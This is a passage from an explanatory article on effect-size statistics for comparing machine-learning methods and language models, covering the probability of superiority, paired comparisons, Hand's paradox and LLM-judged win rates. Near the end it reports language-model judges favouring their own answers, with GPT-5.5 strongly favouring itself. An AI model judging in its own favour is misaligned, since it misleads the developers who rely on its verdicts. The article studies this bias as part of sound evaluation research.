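Unlike the probability of superiority as defined earlier, this compares each run of A with only one run of B and gives no credit for ties. Ties are rare when a test set is large, but if two equally good methods tie on 10% of splits, each will get 0.45 on average.

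The decision depends on a 95% percentile bootstrap interval for this probability. A result has to meet two conditions:

- The lower end is above 0.5, which makes the result "significant".
- The upper end is above 0.75, which makes it "meaningful".

The second condition is needed because, with enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Bouthillier and colleagues write that the research community should set the threshold, but they suggest 0.75 because it separated chance variation from published improvements on their five tasks.

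The 0.75 threshold corresponds to a d of about 0.95, which is "large" by Cohen's labels but modest by the standards of machine learning papers. Using results from a public leaderboard site, the paper estimated that the average published improvement was 1.9952 standard deviations, which converts to a probability of Φ(1.9952/√2) ≈ 0.92. That improvement is about twice as large as the threshold requires, although an appendix describes 0.75 as representative of published improvements. Published gains probably overstate the true ones, because a method is more likely to set a record on a lucky run.

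The appendix also estimates that the rule needs 29 runs per method to keep the risks of a false alarm and of missing a true probability of 0.75 at 5% each. By the same formula, detecting 0.60 takes 181 runs and detecting 0.55 takes 722.

The formula assumes that researchers compare every run of A with every run of B, so 29 runs of each give 841 comparisons. The rule uses only 29 comparisons. If two runs on the same split are no more alike than any other two, 29 comparisons detect a true probability of superiority of 0.75 only about 83% of the time.

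### What the simulation showed

To test the rule, Bouthillier and colleagues simulated pairs of methods whose true probability P(A > B) ranged from 0.4 to 1. The scores were normally distributed, with the spread they had measured on the real tasks. They compared three ways of deciding whether A is better:

| Way of deciding | Accepts A although it has no advantage | Misses a true probability above 0.75 |
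|---|---|---|
| One run of each method | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs of each | under 5% | about 90% |
| 75% rule with 50 runs of each | about 5% | about 30% |

The figures for the 75% rule hold even with the procedure that saves compute by searching for hyperparameters only once. With the procedure that uses more compute, the rule's decisions were close to the best possible.

Averaging 50 runs missed more improvements than a single run did because the threshold was so high. A was accepted only if it led by 1.9952σ, the size of the typical published gain, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. A method with a true probability of superiority of 0.75 leads by only 0.95σ. With 50 runs of each method, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 0.2σ, so the measured lead will almost never reach 2σ. A single run is so noisy that the lead exceeds 2σ by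 luck about 23% of the time, so it misses fewer improvements. Single runs of two equal methods also differ by that much in A's favour about 8% of the time, close to the simulated rate of false alarms.

The simulation therefore shows that a threshold of 2σ is a bad test for gains of 1σ, but it is weak evidence for preferring the probability of superiority to d or to an ordinary t-test. Bouthillier and colleagues themselves say that the main problem with comparing averages is the threshold, and that a t-test avoids this problem by accounting for the variance and the number of runs.

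A second set of simulations in the paper used an adjustable threshold for the difference between averages, Φ⁻¹(γ)σ, where γ is the required probability. This formula omits the √2 in the usual conversion. For γ = 0.75 it gives 0.67σ instead of 0.95σ, and a lead of 0.67σ corresponds to a probability of only 0.68. The formula would be right if σ were the standard deviation of the difference between paired runs, but elsewhere in the paper σ is the standard deviation of one method's scores.

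### Why the upper end is a weak test

The rule for a "meaningful" result depends only on the upper end of the interval. A result therefore passes whenever the data can't rule out a 75% win rate for A, even if the estimated rate is lower. Less data makes the interval wider and the condition easier to meet.

The table shows the smallest number of wins that passes both conditions, assuming no ties:

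| Splits | Wins needed | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| 29 | 20 | 69% | 0.52 to 0.86 |
| 50 | 33 | 66% | 0.52 to 0.78 |
| 100 | 67 | 67% | 0.58 to 0.76 |
| 1,000 | about 723 | 72% | 0.69 to 0.75 |

With 50 splits or fewer, any interval that lies entirely above 0.5 also extends above 0.75, so the second condition never changes the result and the rule is an ordinary significance test. This applies to both the recommended 29 runs and the 50 runs in the simulation. The 0.75 threshold matters only with more runs, and even with 1,000 splits, A can pass by winning 72% of them.

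Methods whose true probability is well below 0.75 therefore often pass. With 50 splits, a method with a true probability of 0.65 passes about half the time. The simulation's 5% false alarm rate doesn't count these cases, because it covers only methods with no advantage.

A stricter rule would require the lower end of the interval to exceed 0.75. With 29 splits, A would then need 26 wins instead of 20. Passing would show that A wins at least 75% of the time, but a method that truly wins 80% of the time would need about 250 splits to have an even chance of passing, which is too many for most research budgets. Requiring the estimate itself to reach 0.75, which takes 22 wins out of 29, is a reasonable compromise. Whichever rule researchers use, they should report the estimate and the interval, because "significant and meaningful" could apply to an estimated win rate of 66% or 99%.

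### Averaging over tasks

The 75% rule applies to one task at a time, while reinforcement learning researchers usually test a method on a whole set of games or simulated robots. Training is expensive, so they typically run each method only three to ten times per task. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, wanted measures that work with so few runs. One of them is the average probability of improvement. For methods X and Y on M tasks, it is

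P(X > Y) = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_M) / M

Each P in the sum is the probability of superiority on one task, with ties counted as half. The average is the chance that X scores higher when comparing one random run of each method on a randomly chosen task.

Averaging probabilities instead of scores prevents one very high score from dominating the result. Researchers often rescale Atari scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is the level of an average human. Two of the methods Agarwal and colleagues examined scored above 50 on the game James Bond. In an average over 55 games, that one score adds about 0.9, as much as human-level play on 50 other games. A single game can add at most 1/55 to the average probability.

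The paper computes the confidence interval with a stratified bootstrap of 2,000 repetitions, each of which resamples the runs of each task separately before averaging over the tasks. Agarwal and colleagues released a free software library, rliable, that does these calculations.

Combining tasks makes the estimate much more precise. With ten runs per method on one task, the estimated probability for two equally good methods has a margin of error of about 0.26. Averaging over 16 tasks reduces it to about 0.065. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for average and median scores were too narrow with only three runs per task, and intervals for the probability of superiority probably have the same problem.

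The narrow interval applies only to the tasks in the benchmark, because the bootstrap resamples runs but not tasks. It estimates how much the result would vary if someone repeated the experiment on the same games. When Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games in an Atari benchmark, the intervals for other summary scores became much wider.

### What claimed improvements looked like

Agarwal and colleagues applied the measure to Procgen, a benchmark of 16 varied tasks that tests whether an agent can generalise. Using ten runs per task for each of six published methods, they compared pairs in which researchers had claimed that one method was better than the other. Some of the claimed improvements had a probability of superiority of only 50–70%. The probability that UCB-DrAC would beat PLR, the method it was supposed to improve on, was only 40–50%.

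The paper describes these figures as showing "how likely an improvement is", which is easy to misread as the chance that the improvement is real. With 16 tasks and ten runs, an estimate of 0.60 would be clearly above 0.5, so the advantage would almost certainly be real for that benchmark. It would also be modest, because the older method would still win 40% of random pairings of runs. The UCB-DrAC result is more damaging because it suggests that the claimed advantage didn't exist.

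The average also doesn't show on how many tasks the new method is better. Suppose X has an average probability of 0.75 over 16 tasks. Each of the following patterns would produce it:

- X has a probability of 0.75 on every task.
- X wins every pairing on eight tasks and is level with Y on the other eight.
- X wins every pairing on 12 tasks and loses every pairing on the other four.

The first method is slightly unreliable on every task, while the third clearly fails on a quarter of them. A table or chart of the individual tasks would immediately show the difference.

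For the same reason, the 0.75 threshold doesn't transfer neatly from a single task to an average across tasks. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless adopt it, along with the upper-end rule. They call an average significant if its interval excludes 0.5 and "meaningful" if the interval's upper end exceeds 0.75. They cite the earlier paper for the threshold, but that paper tested 0.75 only on separate tasks, where it compared two methods' runs on the same problem.

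### Two recent examples

*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) used the probability of superiority to compare ways of training teams of agents. The agents fought simulated battles modelled on the video game StarCraft II and were rewarded only for winning. The new method, ICRL, learns which actions tend to lead towards a goal state, such as having no enemies left. The researchers compared it with an established method, MAPPO, using five training runs per method in each environment.

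They calculated the probability of improvement over all the StarCraft environments in two ways:

| Score for each run | Probability that ICRL beats MAPPO | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best win rate at any point in training | 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Win rate at the end of training | 0.86 | 0.73 to 0.95 |

Both intervals are well above 0.5, so the advantage is clear either way, but the main text mentions only the 94%, and the 86% appears in an appendix. The scoring behind the 94% favours methods that do well briefly, even if they later get worse. Agarwal and colleagues had warned against this kind of scoring. CURL's reported result was the best of ten evaluations during training, and the older method DER did far better than CURL when they scored it the same way.

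The average also includes an exception. MAPPO learned a more successful strategy on average than ICRL in a battle between teams with randomised units and starting positions, when each method controlled five agents. In four of the five standard environments, MAPPO never won a battle, so ICRL's probability of superiority there was 1 by the first way of scoring.

*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) studied a widely used method for training agents such as simulated robots. Among other things, it tested whether it helps to train on stored experience ("replay") instead of only on fresh experience. The researchers ran this test on 14 tasks with two versions of the method, and calculated how often a random run with replay beats a random run without it.

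Kleuker and colleagues drew the hyperparameters for each run at random, along with the seed, instead of tuning each method first. The probability of superiority therefore also reflects how well a method works without careful tuning for the task, which is useful to someone deploying it on a new one.

However, they misinterpret the interval. They write that the interval for the probability of improvement "does not contain zero" and conclude that the improvement is statistically significant. Zero is the right comparison for a difference between two averages, Cohen's d and Cliff's delta, which are all zero when neither variant has an advantage. The probability of improvement is 0.5 in that case. A value of zero would mean that replay loses every pairing on every task.

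Almost any result would pass a test that checks only whether the interval excludes zero. An interval from 0.15 to 0.25 would pass, for example, even though it would mean that the method with replay loses about 80% of pairings and that replay makes the method significantly worse.

The conclusion may well be right. At the same setting, the versions with replay also had higher average scores on both groups of tasks. The chart of the probabilities has a dashed line at 0.5, so the researchers evidently knew the correct reference value. But the written argument doesn't establish significance, and readers should check the intervals against that line.

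Anyone who prefers to test against zero can convert both ends of the interval to Cliff's delta. An interval from 0.55 to 0.70 then becomes one from 0.10 to 0.40.

### Applying the rule to language-model agents

Bouthillier and colleagues designed their rule for researchers who train the models they compare. They say it doesn't apply to models available only through a company's interface, because only the test data can still vary. This is too restrictive for today's language-model agents, whose scores also vary when they repeat the same tasks. Researchers can calculate a probability of superiority from an agent's repeated runs, but it covers only chance variation between those runs, not what would happen if the company retrained the model.

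The recommendations in two of the agent studies described earlier, by Conde and colleagues and by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, rely on d instead. Applying the 2021 rule to their results shows how it would work in practice. The intervals below assume normal scores and compare every run of one variant with every run of the other:

| Comparison | Runs per variant | Estimated probability | Approximate 95% interval | Verdict |
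|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentAGI and Strix, finding security flaws | 3 | 0.94 | just under 0.50 to over 0.99 | not significant |
| Larger and smaller model, predicting flight delays | 156 | 0.73 | 0.68 to 0.78 | significant and "meaningful" |
| The pi and OpenCode agents, predicting flight delays | 52 | 0.63 | 0.53 to 0.73 | significant, not "meaningful" |

The comparison with the highest estimate fails because three runs are too few. The larger model passes although its estimate is below 0.75. The gap between pi and OpenCode is probably real but falls short of the threshold. The second condition changes the result here because 52 runs of each give 2,704 comparisons and a fairly narrow interval.

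The conclusion about the larger model also depends on the test data. On the following year's flights, its probability of superiority was only 0.62, and the whole interval would be below 0.75 with the same number of runs. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend testing on several random splits of the data for a related reason, but random splits of one year's flights would not have included the next year's.

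## Which scores should be compared with which?

When two variants answer the same items, "how often does A beat B?" can mean two things. The unpaired probability compares A's score on one random item with B's score on another. The paired probability compares their scores on the same item. The two probabilities can differ widely and can even favour different variants. A team choosing one variant for all its work usually wants the paired probability, which requires both variants' scores on each item. AI evaluations usually provide such paired scores, but most medical trials can't.

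### Random items or the same item

Suppose B scores exactly one point higher than A on every item, and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 10 because some items are much harder than others. Cohen's d is then 0.1. B wins every comparison on the same item, but if the scores are normal, it wins only Φ(0.1/√2) ≈ 52.8% of comparisons when the items are paired at random. A wins the other 47.2%, mostly because its item is easier.

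B scores higher 52.8% of the time when A and B handle different random requests, and 100% of the time when they handle the same request. Neither percentage measures how much better B is. The first is close to 50% because B's one-point advantage is tiny compared with the differences between requests, and the second is 100% because B has that advantage on every request.

The paired probability is simple to calculate:

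P = (items that A wins + ½ × items that tie) / number of items

When scores have no pairs, as in a live trial where each customer's conversation goes to only one of the two assistants, only the unpaired probability can be computed. The average probability used in reinforcement learning is partly paired, since it matches scores by task but compares random runs within each task.

### Cohen's d for paired scores

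Cohen's d has a paired version too, usually written d_z. It divides the average difference between the two scores on an item by the standard deviation of those differences:

d_z = (M₁ − M₂) / s_diff

The standard deviation of the differences depends on the correlation r between the two variants' scores:

s_diff = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂)

The correlation is close to 1 when both variants find the same items hard and the same items easy. The differences between items then largely cancel out. If both variants have the same standard deviation, the formula simplifies to

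d_z = d / √(2(1 − r))

If the differences are normally distributed, the paired probability is Φ(d_z). This formula doesn't need the √2 used in the unpaired conversion because s_diff already includes the variation in both scores.

The support assistant's new variant leads by three points with a standard deviation of 15, so d is 0.2. Suppose both variants had handled the same requests:

| Correlation between the variants' scores | d | d_z | Unpaired probability | Paired probability |
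|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.556 | 0.579 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.556 | 0.673 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 1.41 | 0.556 | 0.921 |

The lead is three points in every row. In the earlier example, where B was one point ahead on every item, the differences didn't vary, so d_z would be infinite.

*Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* criticizes the use of the name Cohen's d for effect sizes calculated in different ways. In its example, two sets of scores have means of 7.7 and 8.7 and standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.82. Partial eta squared, a measure of how much variation an effect explains, is 0.26 if different people gave the two sets of scores and 0.71 if the same people gave both. These figures imply a d of 1.13 for different people and a d_z of about 1.5 for the same people. If the scores are normally distributed,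 the probability of superiority is 0.79 when comparing scores from two random people and 0.93 when comparing two scores from the same person.

Caldwell and Vigotsky (2020), in *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science*, call d_z a signal-to-noise measure because it reflects how consistent a change is, while the ordinary d describes the size of the change relative to the spread of scores. They ask how much consistency would count as "large" and suggest considering Φ(d_z) instead of d_z. This probability shows the direction and consistency of the change without implying that the change is big.

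### A paired d with unpaired labels

Bernard, Das and colleagues (2025), in *EQUATOR*, apply Cohen's labels to a paired d. EQUATOR is an automatic grader in which a small language model compares an answer with an answer key and gives it either 100% or 0%. The researchers used it to re-mark nine models' answers to open-ended logic questions that the benchmark's creators, Williams and Huckle, had already marked:

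| Model | Original score | EQUATOR score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 41.1 | 16.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53.9 | 19.9 | 34.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 52.6 | 38.3 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.1 | 24.0 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large | 49.3 | 29.8 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.8 | 23.0 | 23.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 44.2 | 20.7 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 39.7 | 27.7 | 12.0 |
| Command R | 27.1 | 13.4 | 13.7 |

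Here the nine models are the items, and the two ways of marking are the variants. The average difference is 20.38 points and the standard deviation of the differences is 7.16, so the paired d is 2.85. Bernard and colleagues call this "very large", citing Cohen's thresholds.

Cohen illustrated those thresholds with separate groups, such as girls of different ages, so the comparable figure here is the unpaired d. It divides the same 20.38 points by the pooled standard deviation of the scores, 8.99, which gives 2.27. The original score is higher than the EQUATOR score in 76 of the 81 possible pairings, an unpaired probability of 0.94. The five exceptions all involve the low original scores of Command R and Gemini 1.0 Pro. When each model's two scores are compared, the original is higher for all nine models.

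Any of these figures would be called "large", so the mix-up does little harm here. It matters more for smaller effects. If two variants' scores have a correlation of 0.9, a d_z of 0.8 corresponds to an ordinary d of only 0.36.

The same paper also shows that the paired probability can differ from the one the paired d implies. In another experiment, Bernard and colleagues re-marked 13 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with EQUATOR and found a paired d of 1.07. The unpaired d is about 1.0, and the score under the original marking is higher in 129 of the 169 possible pairings, or 76%. Yet every model scored lower under EQUATOR, so the paired probability is 1, as it was for the nine models, and not the 86% given by Φ(1.07). The paired d is much lower than 2.85 because the drops varied more in size, from 1.4 points for GPT-4o to 36.8 for o1-preview.

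The paired comparison is the natural one because the question is whether changing the marking lowers the same model's score. We can't tell from any of these numbers which marking is more accurate, because a grader that wrongly rejected many correct answers would also lower every model's score.

### Hand's paradox

The two probabilities can favour different variants. Suppose A and B answer three items:

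| Item | A's score | B's score | Better variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | B, by 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | B, by 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | A, by 5 |

A's 2 is higher than one of B's scores, its 4 is higher than two, and its 6 is higher than all three. A has the higher score in six of the nine possible pairings, so the unpaired probability is 6/9 ≈ 0.67 in favour of A. But B scores higher on two of the three items, so the paired probability is 0.67 in favour of B.

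This is called Hand's paradox, after the statistician David Hand, who described it in 1992. It arises because A's one big win changes the ranking of the scores a lot, while B's two narrow wins barely change it. *Who's Winning?* (2026), a paper on clinical trials, cites Michael Fay and colleagues for a precise version of this explanation, in which the unpaired probability equals one half plus the average change in quantile (a score's position in the distribution).

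In the example, A's scores of 2, 4 and 6 are at the 17th, 50th and 83rd percentiles of A's own distribution, counting each score as half below itself. B's scores of 3, 5 and 1 would be at the 33rd, 67th and 0th percentiles of A's distribution. Switching from A to B moves the first two items up by 17 percentile points each and the third down by 83. The average change is −17 points, so B's unpaired probability is 50% − 17% = 33%, which means B scores higher in three of the nine pairings.

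The paired probability is not always the better guide. A has the higher average, 4 to B's 3, and if the third item is a medical question on which a very bad answer could hurt someone, A is clearly the better choice. But "A wins 67% of the time" does not mean that A will do better on most of a team's requests.

Reversing the order of B's scores across the items can change the paired probability but not the unpaired one, which does not depend on which item each score belongs to. If B had scored 1, 3 and 5 on the three items, A would have won all three, but still only six of the nine possible pairings of an A score with a B score.

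### What separate groups reveal about single cases

Hand (1994), in *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, argues that the real question in many medical trials is whether a future patient will score higher under treatment A or B. A patient can rarely receive both treatments under the same conditions, so the usual trial gives each treatment to a different group. The Mann–Whitney test, which Hand calls the Wilcoxon test, then compares the scores of different people. It can indicate that A is more effective even when most patients would do better with B.

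Statisticians still make this mistake. Greenland, Fay and colleagues (2020), in *On Causal Inferences for Personalized Medicine*, correct a 2016 article by Eugene Demidenko that had become one of the most downloaded in *The American Statistician*. In Demidenko's example, patients on a weight-loss drug were on average one pound lighter than patients on a placebo. A random patient on the drug had a 48.6% chance of being heavier than a random patient on the placebo, and Demidenko described this as the proportion of patients who get worse after the treatment. But the figure would still be 48.6% if the drug had made every patient exactly one pound lighter than they would otherwise have been, in which case it would have harmed nobody.

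Separate groups can still set limits on the share of individuals who do better. If the scores are normal with equal standard deviations, the variant with the lower average can win at most the share of the two distributions that overlaps:

largest share of items that the weaker variant can win = 2Φ(−d/2)

To reach this limit, the weaker variant has to win by a hair on every item in the overlapping part and lose badly on all the others. At the opposite extreme, the stronger variant wins every item by the same amount. The table shows what an unpaired result alone would allow:

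| Cohen's d | Unpaired probability for the stronger variant | Share of items on which it could be better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.556 | 8% to 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 20% to 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.714 | 31% to 100% |
| 1.35 | 0.830 | 50% to 100% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 68% to 100% |

A reversal is therefore possible whenever d is below 1.35, which corresponds to an unpaired probability below 0.83. Greenland and colleagues give the same limits and credit them to Hand's original paper and to a 2018 paper by Fay and colleagues.

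The lowest figures in the table are unlikely in practice, because the paired results are usually positively correlated. Age, genes and general health affect a person's results under both treatments, and hard items are usually hard for both variants. If the differences between the variants are normally distributed, a reversal can't happen, because the average difference is also the median difference. A reversal requires a lopsided pattern, with many small gains and a few large losses, or many small losses and a few large gains. *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026), another paper on medical trials, notes that guaranteeing agreement between the two measures requires strong assumptions, such as a treatment that changes every patient's outcome by the same amount.

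As a compromise, *Rethinking the Win Ratio* (2025) proposes comparing each patient with a patient in the other group who has the same relevant characteristics, such as age or severity of illness. A company running a live trial could similarly compare refund requests with refund requests and technical questions with technical questions. This removes much of the effect of one variant happening to receive easier requests, but only to the extent that the categories capture what makes a request difficult.

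AI evaluators can usually avoid this problem. Hand notes that researchers can estimate the paired probability directly when each subject can receive both treatments and the first doesn't affect the second. A person who has learned to read with one method can't start again with another, but an evaluator can give the same prompt to two variants, each in a fresh conversation. When paired scores are available, there is little reason to report only the unpaired probability.

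### Pass-or-fail items

Hand's paradox can't occur with pass-or-fail scores if ties count as half, because the paired and unpaired probabilities are then equal and depend only on the two pass rates. Pairing changes only how often the variants tie and how precise the estimate is.

Suppose A passes 65% of items and B passes 60%, with a correlation of 0.3 between their results:

| Comparison | A passes, B fails | B passes, A fails | Tie | Probability for A |
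|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 26% | 21% | 53% | 0.525 |
| Same item | 19% | 14% | 67% | 0.525 |

The extra ties make the paired comparison more precise, because items that both variants pass or both fail add no noise to the difference. With 1,000 items, a test that treats the two sets of results as independent gives a p-value of about 0.02. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for pass-or-fail results, uses only the 190 items that A alone passes and the 140 that B alone passes, and gives a p-value of about 0.006.

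In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) argues for paired tests because language models on a leaderboard answer the same prompts and tend to solve many of the same ones. A formula for independent samples therefore exaggerates the uncertainty. Across 40 pairs of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the independent formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one.

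In the example above, an 80% chance of a significant result requires 1,028 shared items. A common shortcut gives about half that number. It starts with the 736 items that several popular calculators return using Cohen's h, a relative of d for comparing two percentages, then multiplies by 1 − r, or 0.7, to adjust for pairing, which gives 515. This is too low because the 736 accounts for only one variant's variance, while the difference between two variants includes the variance of both.

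Even paired tests leave many rankings unsettled. Kotawala checked whether each benchmark had enough items for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one displayed. There were too few items for 11 of the 40 pairs, and for four of the nine pairs of neighbours among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions. That last count rose from four to six when Kotawala accounted for questions on the same subject tending to produce similar results.

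The single probability also loses information in the paired data. Greenland and colleagues point out that when ties count as half, it is no longer a share of individuals. The paired probability is 0.75 for a new variant that improves half of the items and worsens none, and also for one that improves three-quarters of the items and worsens the rest. It is better to report the shares of items that improved, worsened and stayed the same.

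### Which items an update changes

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, did this for two updates to small language models, using 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions on physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, so a question's score is the number of correct answers out of ten. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 38.6%, up from 37.0% for Llama 3 8B. Qwen3-8B averaged 47.7%, up from 44.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

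To separate real changes from chance, Cacioli borrowed the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error would explain. It divides the change in a score by the standard error of the difference, and a result beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as reliable. Questions on which both versions were always right, or both always wrong, couldn't show a change, and Cacioli left them out. Over half of the questions were excluded in this way. These were the results for the rest:

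| Update | Items analysed | Reliably better | Reliably worse | No reliable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 952 | 34% | 28% | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen3 | 652 | 47% | 39% | 14% |

The gains exceeded the losses by only 51 items for Llama and 52 for Qwen. For single attempts at a question, the probability of superiority is 0.508 for the Llama update and 0.514 for the Qwen update, whether or not the attempts are paired by question. Both values are close to 0.5, which would mean no difference, although the results on hundreds of items had changed.

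The exact counts are uncertain. The threshold for a reliable change is only two answers out of ten for both updates, which is too lenient for items of medium difficulty. If two versions both have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their scores will differ by two or more about half the time. The threshold is low because Cacioli uses a single standard error for all 2,000 items, including those that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, which have almost no random variation. Cacioli acknowledges that this is a simplification, but found even more reliable changes when calculating the standard error separately by difficulty. The paper also gives a second, lower total for Llama of 426 changed items (220 better and 206 worse) instead of 591.

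However, chance can't explain the largest changes. Among the items that changed reliably, the median shift was five answers out of ten for Llama and nine out of ten for Qwen. Two equally good versions would differ by nine or more answers on a given question less than one time in 10,000. The Qwen update in particular clearly replaced many correct answers with wrong ones, and an even larger number of wrong answers with correct ones.

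Part of the pattern is also predictable from the old scores. Among questions that Llama 3 got right no more than twice in ten attempts, 163 improved and none got worse. Among those it got right at least eight times, 105 got worse and none improved. A score near zero has little room to fall, and some low scores were partly due to bad luck that a second set of attempts would be unlikely to repeat. Comparing two batches of answers from the old version would show how much change to expect without an update.

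The results by subject are more useful to someone deciding whether to switch. Llama 3.1 improved on more questions than it got worse on in economics, law and psychology, but in physics it improved on only about two questions for every three it got worse on. Qwen3 gained in physics, but in law it improved on only four questions for every five it got worse on. A law firm that switched from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen3 could therefore have lost accuracy, despite Qwen3's higher overall score.

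## Is a win rate the same thing?

A win rate is almost the same as the probability of superiority. In a head-to-head evaluation, two variants answer the same prompt and a person or a model picks the better answer. A variant's win rate, with ties counted as half, is the probability of superiority for scores on the same prompt, except that nobody scores the answers separately, so its meaning depends on the judge, the prompts and the treatment of ties. Elo and similar systems turn win rates into ratings on one scale, but these ratings understate the gap between versions of the same model and can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

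### Verdicts instead of scores

Suppose the old and new support assistants answer the same 200 requests. A judge prefers the new answer on 90 of them and the old one on 60, and calls the other 50 ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the new assistant's win rate is (90 + 25)/200 = 57.5%.

If the judge had scored every answer and always preferred the higher score, the paired probability of superiority would also be 57.5%. In practice the two methods can differ, because a judge might give two answers four points out of five each but notice that one is clearer when seeing them side by side. Head-to-head verdicts also don't include scores, so you can't use them to calculate Cohen's d or the unpaired probability, or to tell whether the winning answer was any good.

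### How ties change the number

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence, a specialised AI tool for doctors, with three general-purpose models. The main test used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. For questions in their own specialty, 149 US physicians compared pairs of anonymous answers on accuracy and four other qualities. They used a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with "about equal" in the middle.

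The paper's win rate counts only outright wins, so a variant can win fewer than half of the comparisons and still be well ahead. The last two columns show what the same accuracy verdicts give under two other conventions:

| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | About equal | Win rate of the first, ties as half | Win rate of the first, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5 | 45.0% | 14.7% | 40.3% | 65% | 75% |
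| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.5% | 26.4% | 45.1% | 51% | 52% |

OpenEvidence's win rate against GPT-5.5 is 45%, 65% or 75%, depending on the convention. A reader who saw only "45%" might think OpenEvidence lost.

The study's main measure avoids this problem. The win difference is

(wins − losses) / number of comparisons

The win difference is Cliff's delta for head-to-head verdicts, written as a percentage. Halving it and adding 50% gives the win rate, with ties counted as half a win. Averaged over the three opponents, the win differences for accuracy were 24.7% for OpenEvidence (a 62% win rate), −1.5% for Claude (49%), −2.1% for Gemini (49%) and −21.1% for GPT-5.5 (39%). OpenEvidence's win difference was larger on the other four qualities, reaching 38.8% for the quality of its sources.

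The choice of questions and judges may have helped OpenEvidence. The questions came from its own users, and the company ran the survey, emailing 12,000 physicians, of whom 149 finished. OpenEvidence still led among physicians without an account and on questions from HealthBench, a separate benchmark, but by a smaller margin. Feng and colleagues also discuss a study that found the opposite, with general-purpose tools ahead of specialised ones on several qualities. That study took its questions from a workplace version of ChatGPT, and its 12 reviewers scored each answer separately.

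A win rate can also depend on the language of the prompts. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses votes on English, Polish, Russian and Chinese prompts and finds pairs of models where voters' preference changes with the language. The overall win rate for such a pair depends on how many prompts were in each language.

### How much depends on the judge

Many developers use a language model as the judge because it is cheaper than hiring people. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested five such judges on 4,000 comparisons from Arena, a public website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The comparisons covered nine systems, which form 36 pairs. The human votes showed a statistically significant winner for 23 of these pairs.

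| Judge | Verdict changed when the answers swapped places | Pairs ranked in the opposite order to human votes | Significant winners that matched the human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14% | 2 of 36 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17% | 2 of 36 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 6 of 36 | 15 of 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12% | 6 of 36 | 17 of 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22% | 15 of 36 | 7 of 14 |

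When GPT-6 Luna found a significant winner, it agreed with the human voters no more often than chance. With up to 100 verdicts per pair, it failed to settle on the human winner for 16 of the 23 pairs. More verdicts would only have given a more precise estimate of Luna's own preference. Agreement with voters isn't the same as being right, however. The two larger Claude models matched the voters less well than the small one, which could mean that they judged badly or used different criteria.

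The human votes are also noisy, because each comparison gets only one vote from one user. Han and Kim cite an analysis by Arena's own researchers, which found that when twelve judges all chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Some of the other 39% must be unusual votes, but the data can't show how many. Trained experts also disagree. In the clinical study, two physicians comparing the same answers were within one step of each other on the five-step scale only about three-quarters of the time.

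A win rate can also be biased when models judge their own answers. Arena (2026) reports that language models prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. When the models in the clinical study acted as judges, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy, where the physicians had ranked it last. The three judges' combined ranking was almost unrelated to the physicians' ranking, although each judge generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best.

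Self-preference isn't universal. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, rated systems from its own company lower than human voters did. Self-preference also isn't always favouritism. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that when a judge can't solve a question, it may pick its own answer because it judges such questions badly, whoever wrote the answers. Whatever the cause, a team comparing a new model with an old one should not use either as the only judge.

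### Answer order and length

Some judges favour whichever answer comes first. Suppose a judge picks the first answer, whichever it is, on 20% of prompts and prefers variant A on 70% of the rest. A's win rate is then 0.8 × 70% + 20% = 76% if it always comes first, and 0.8 × 70% = 56% if it always comes second.

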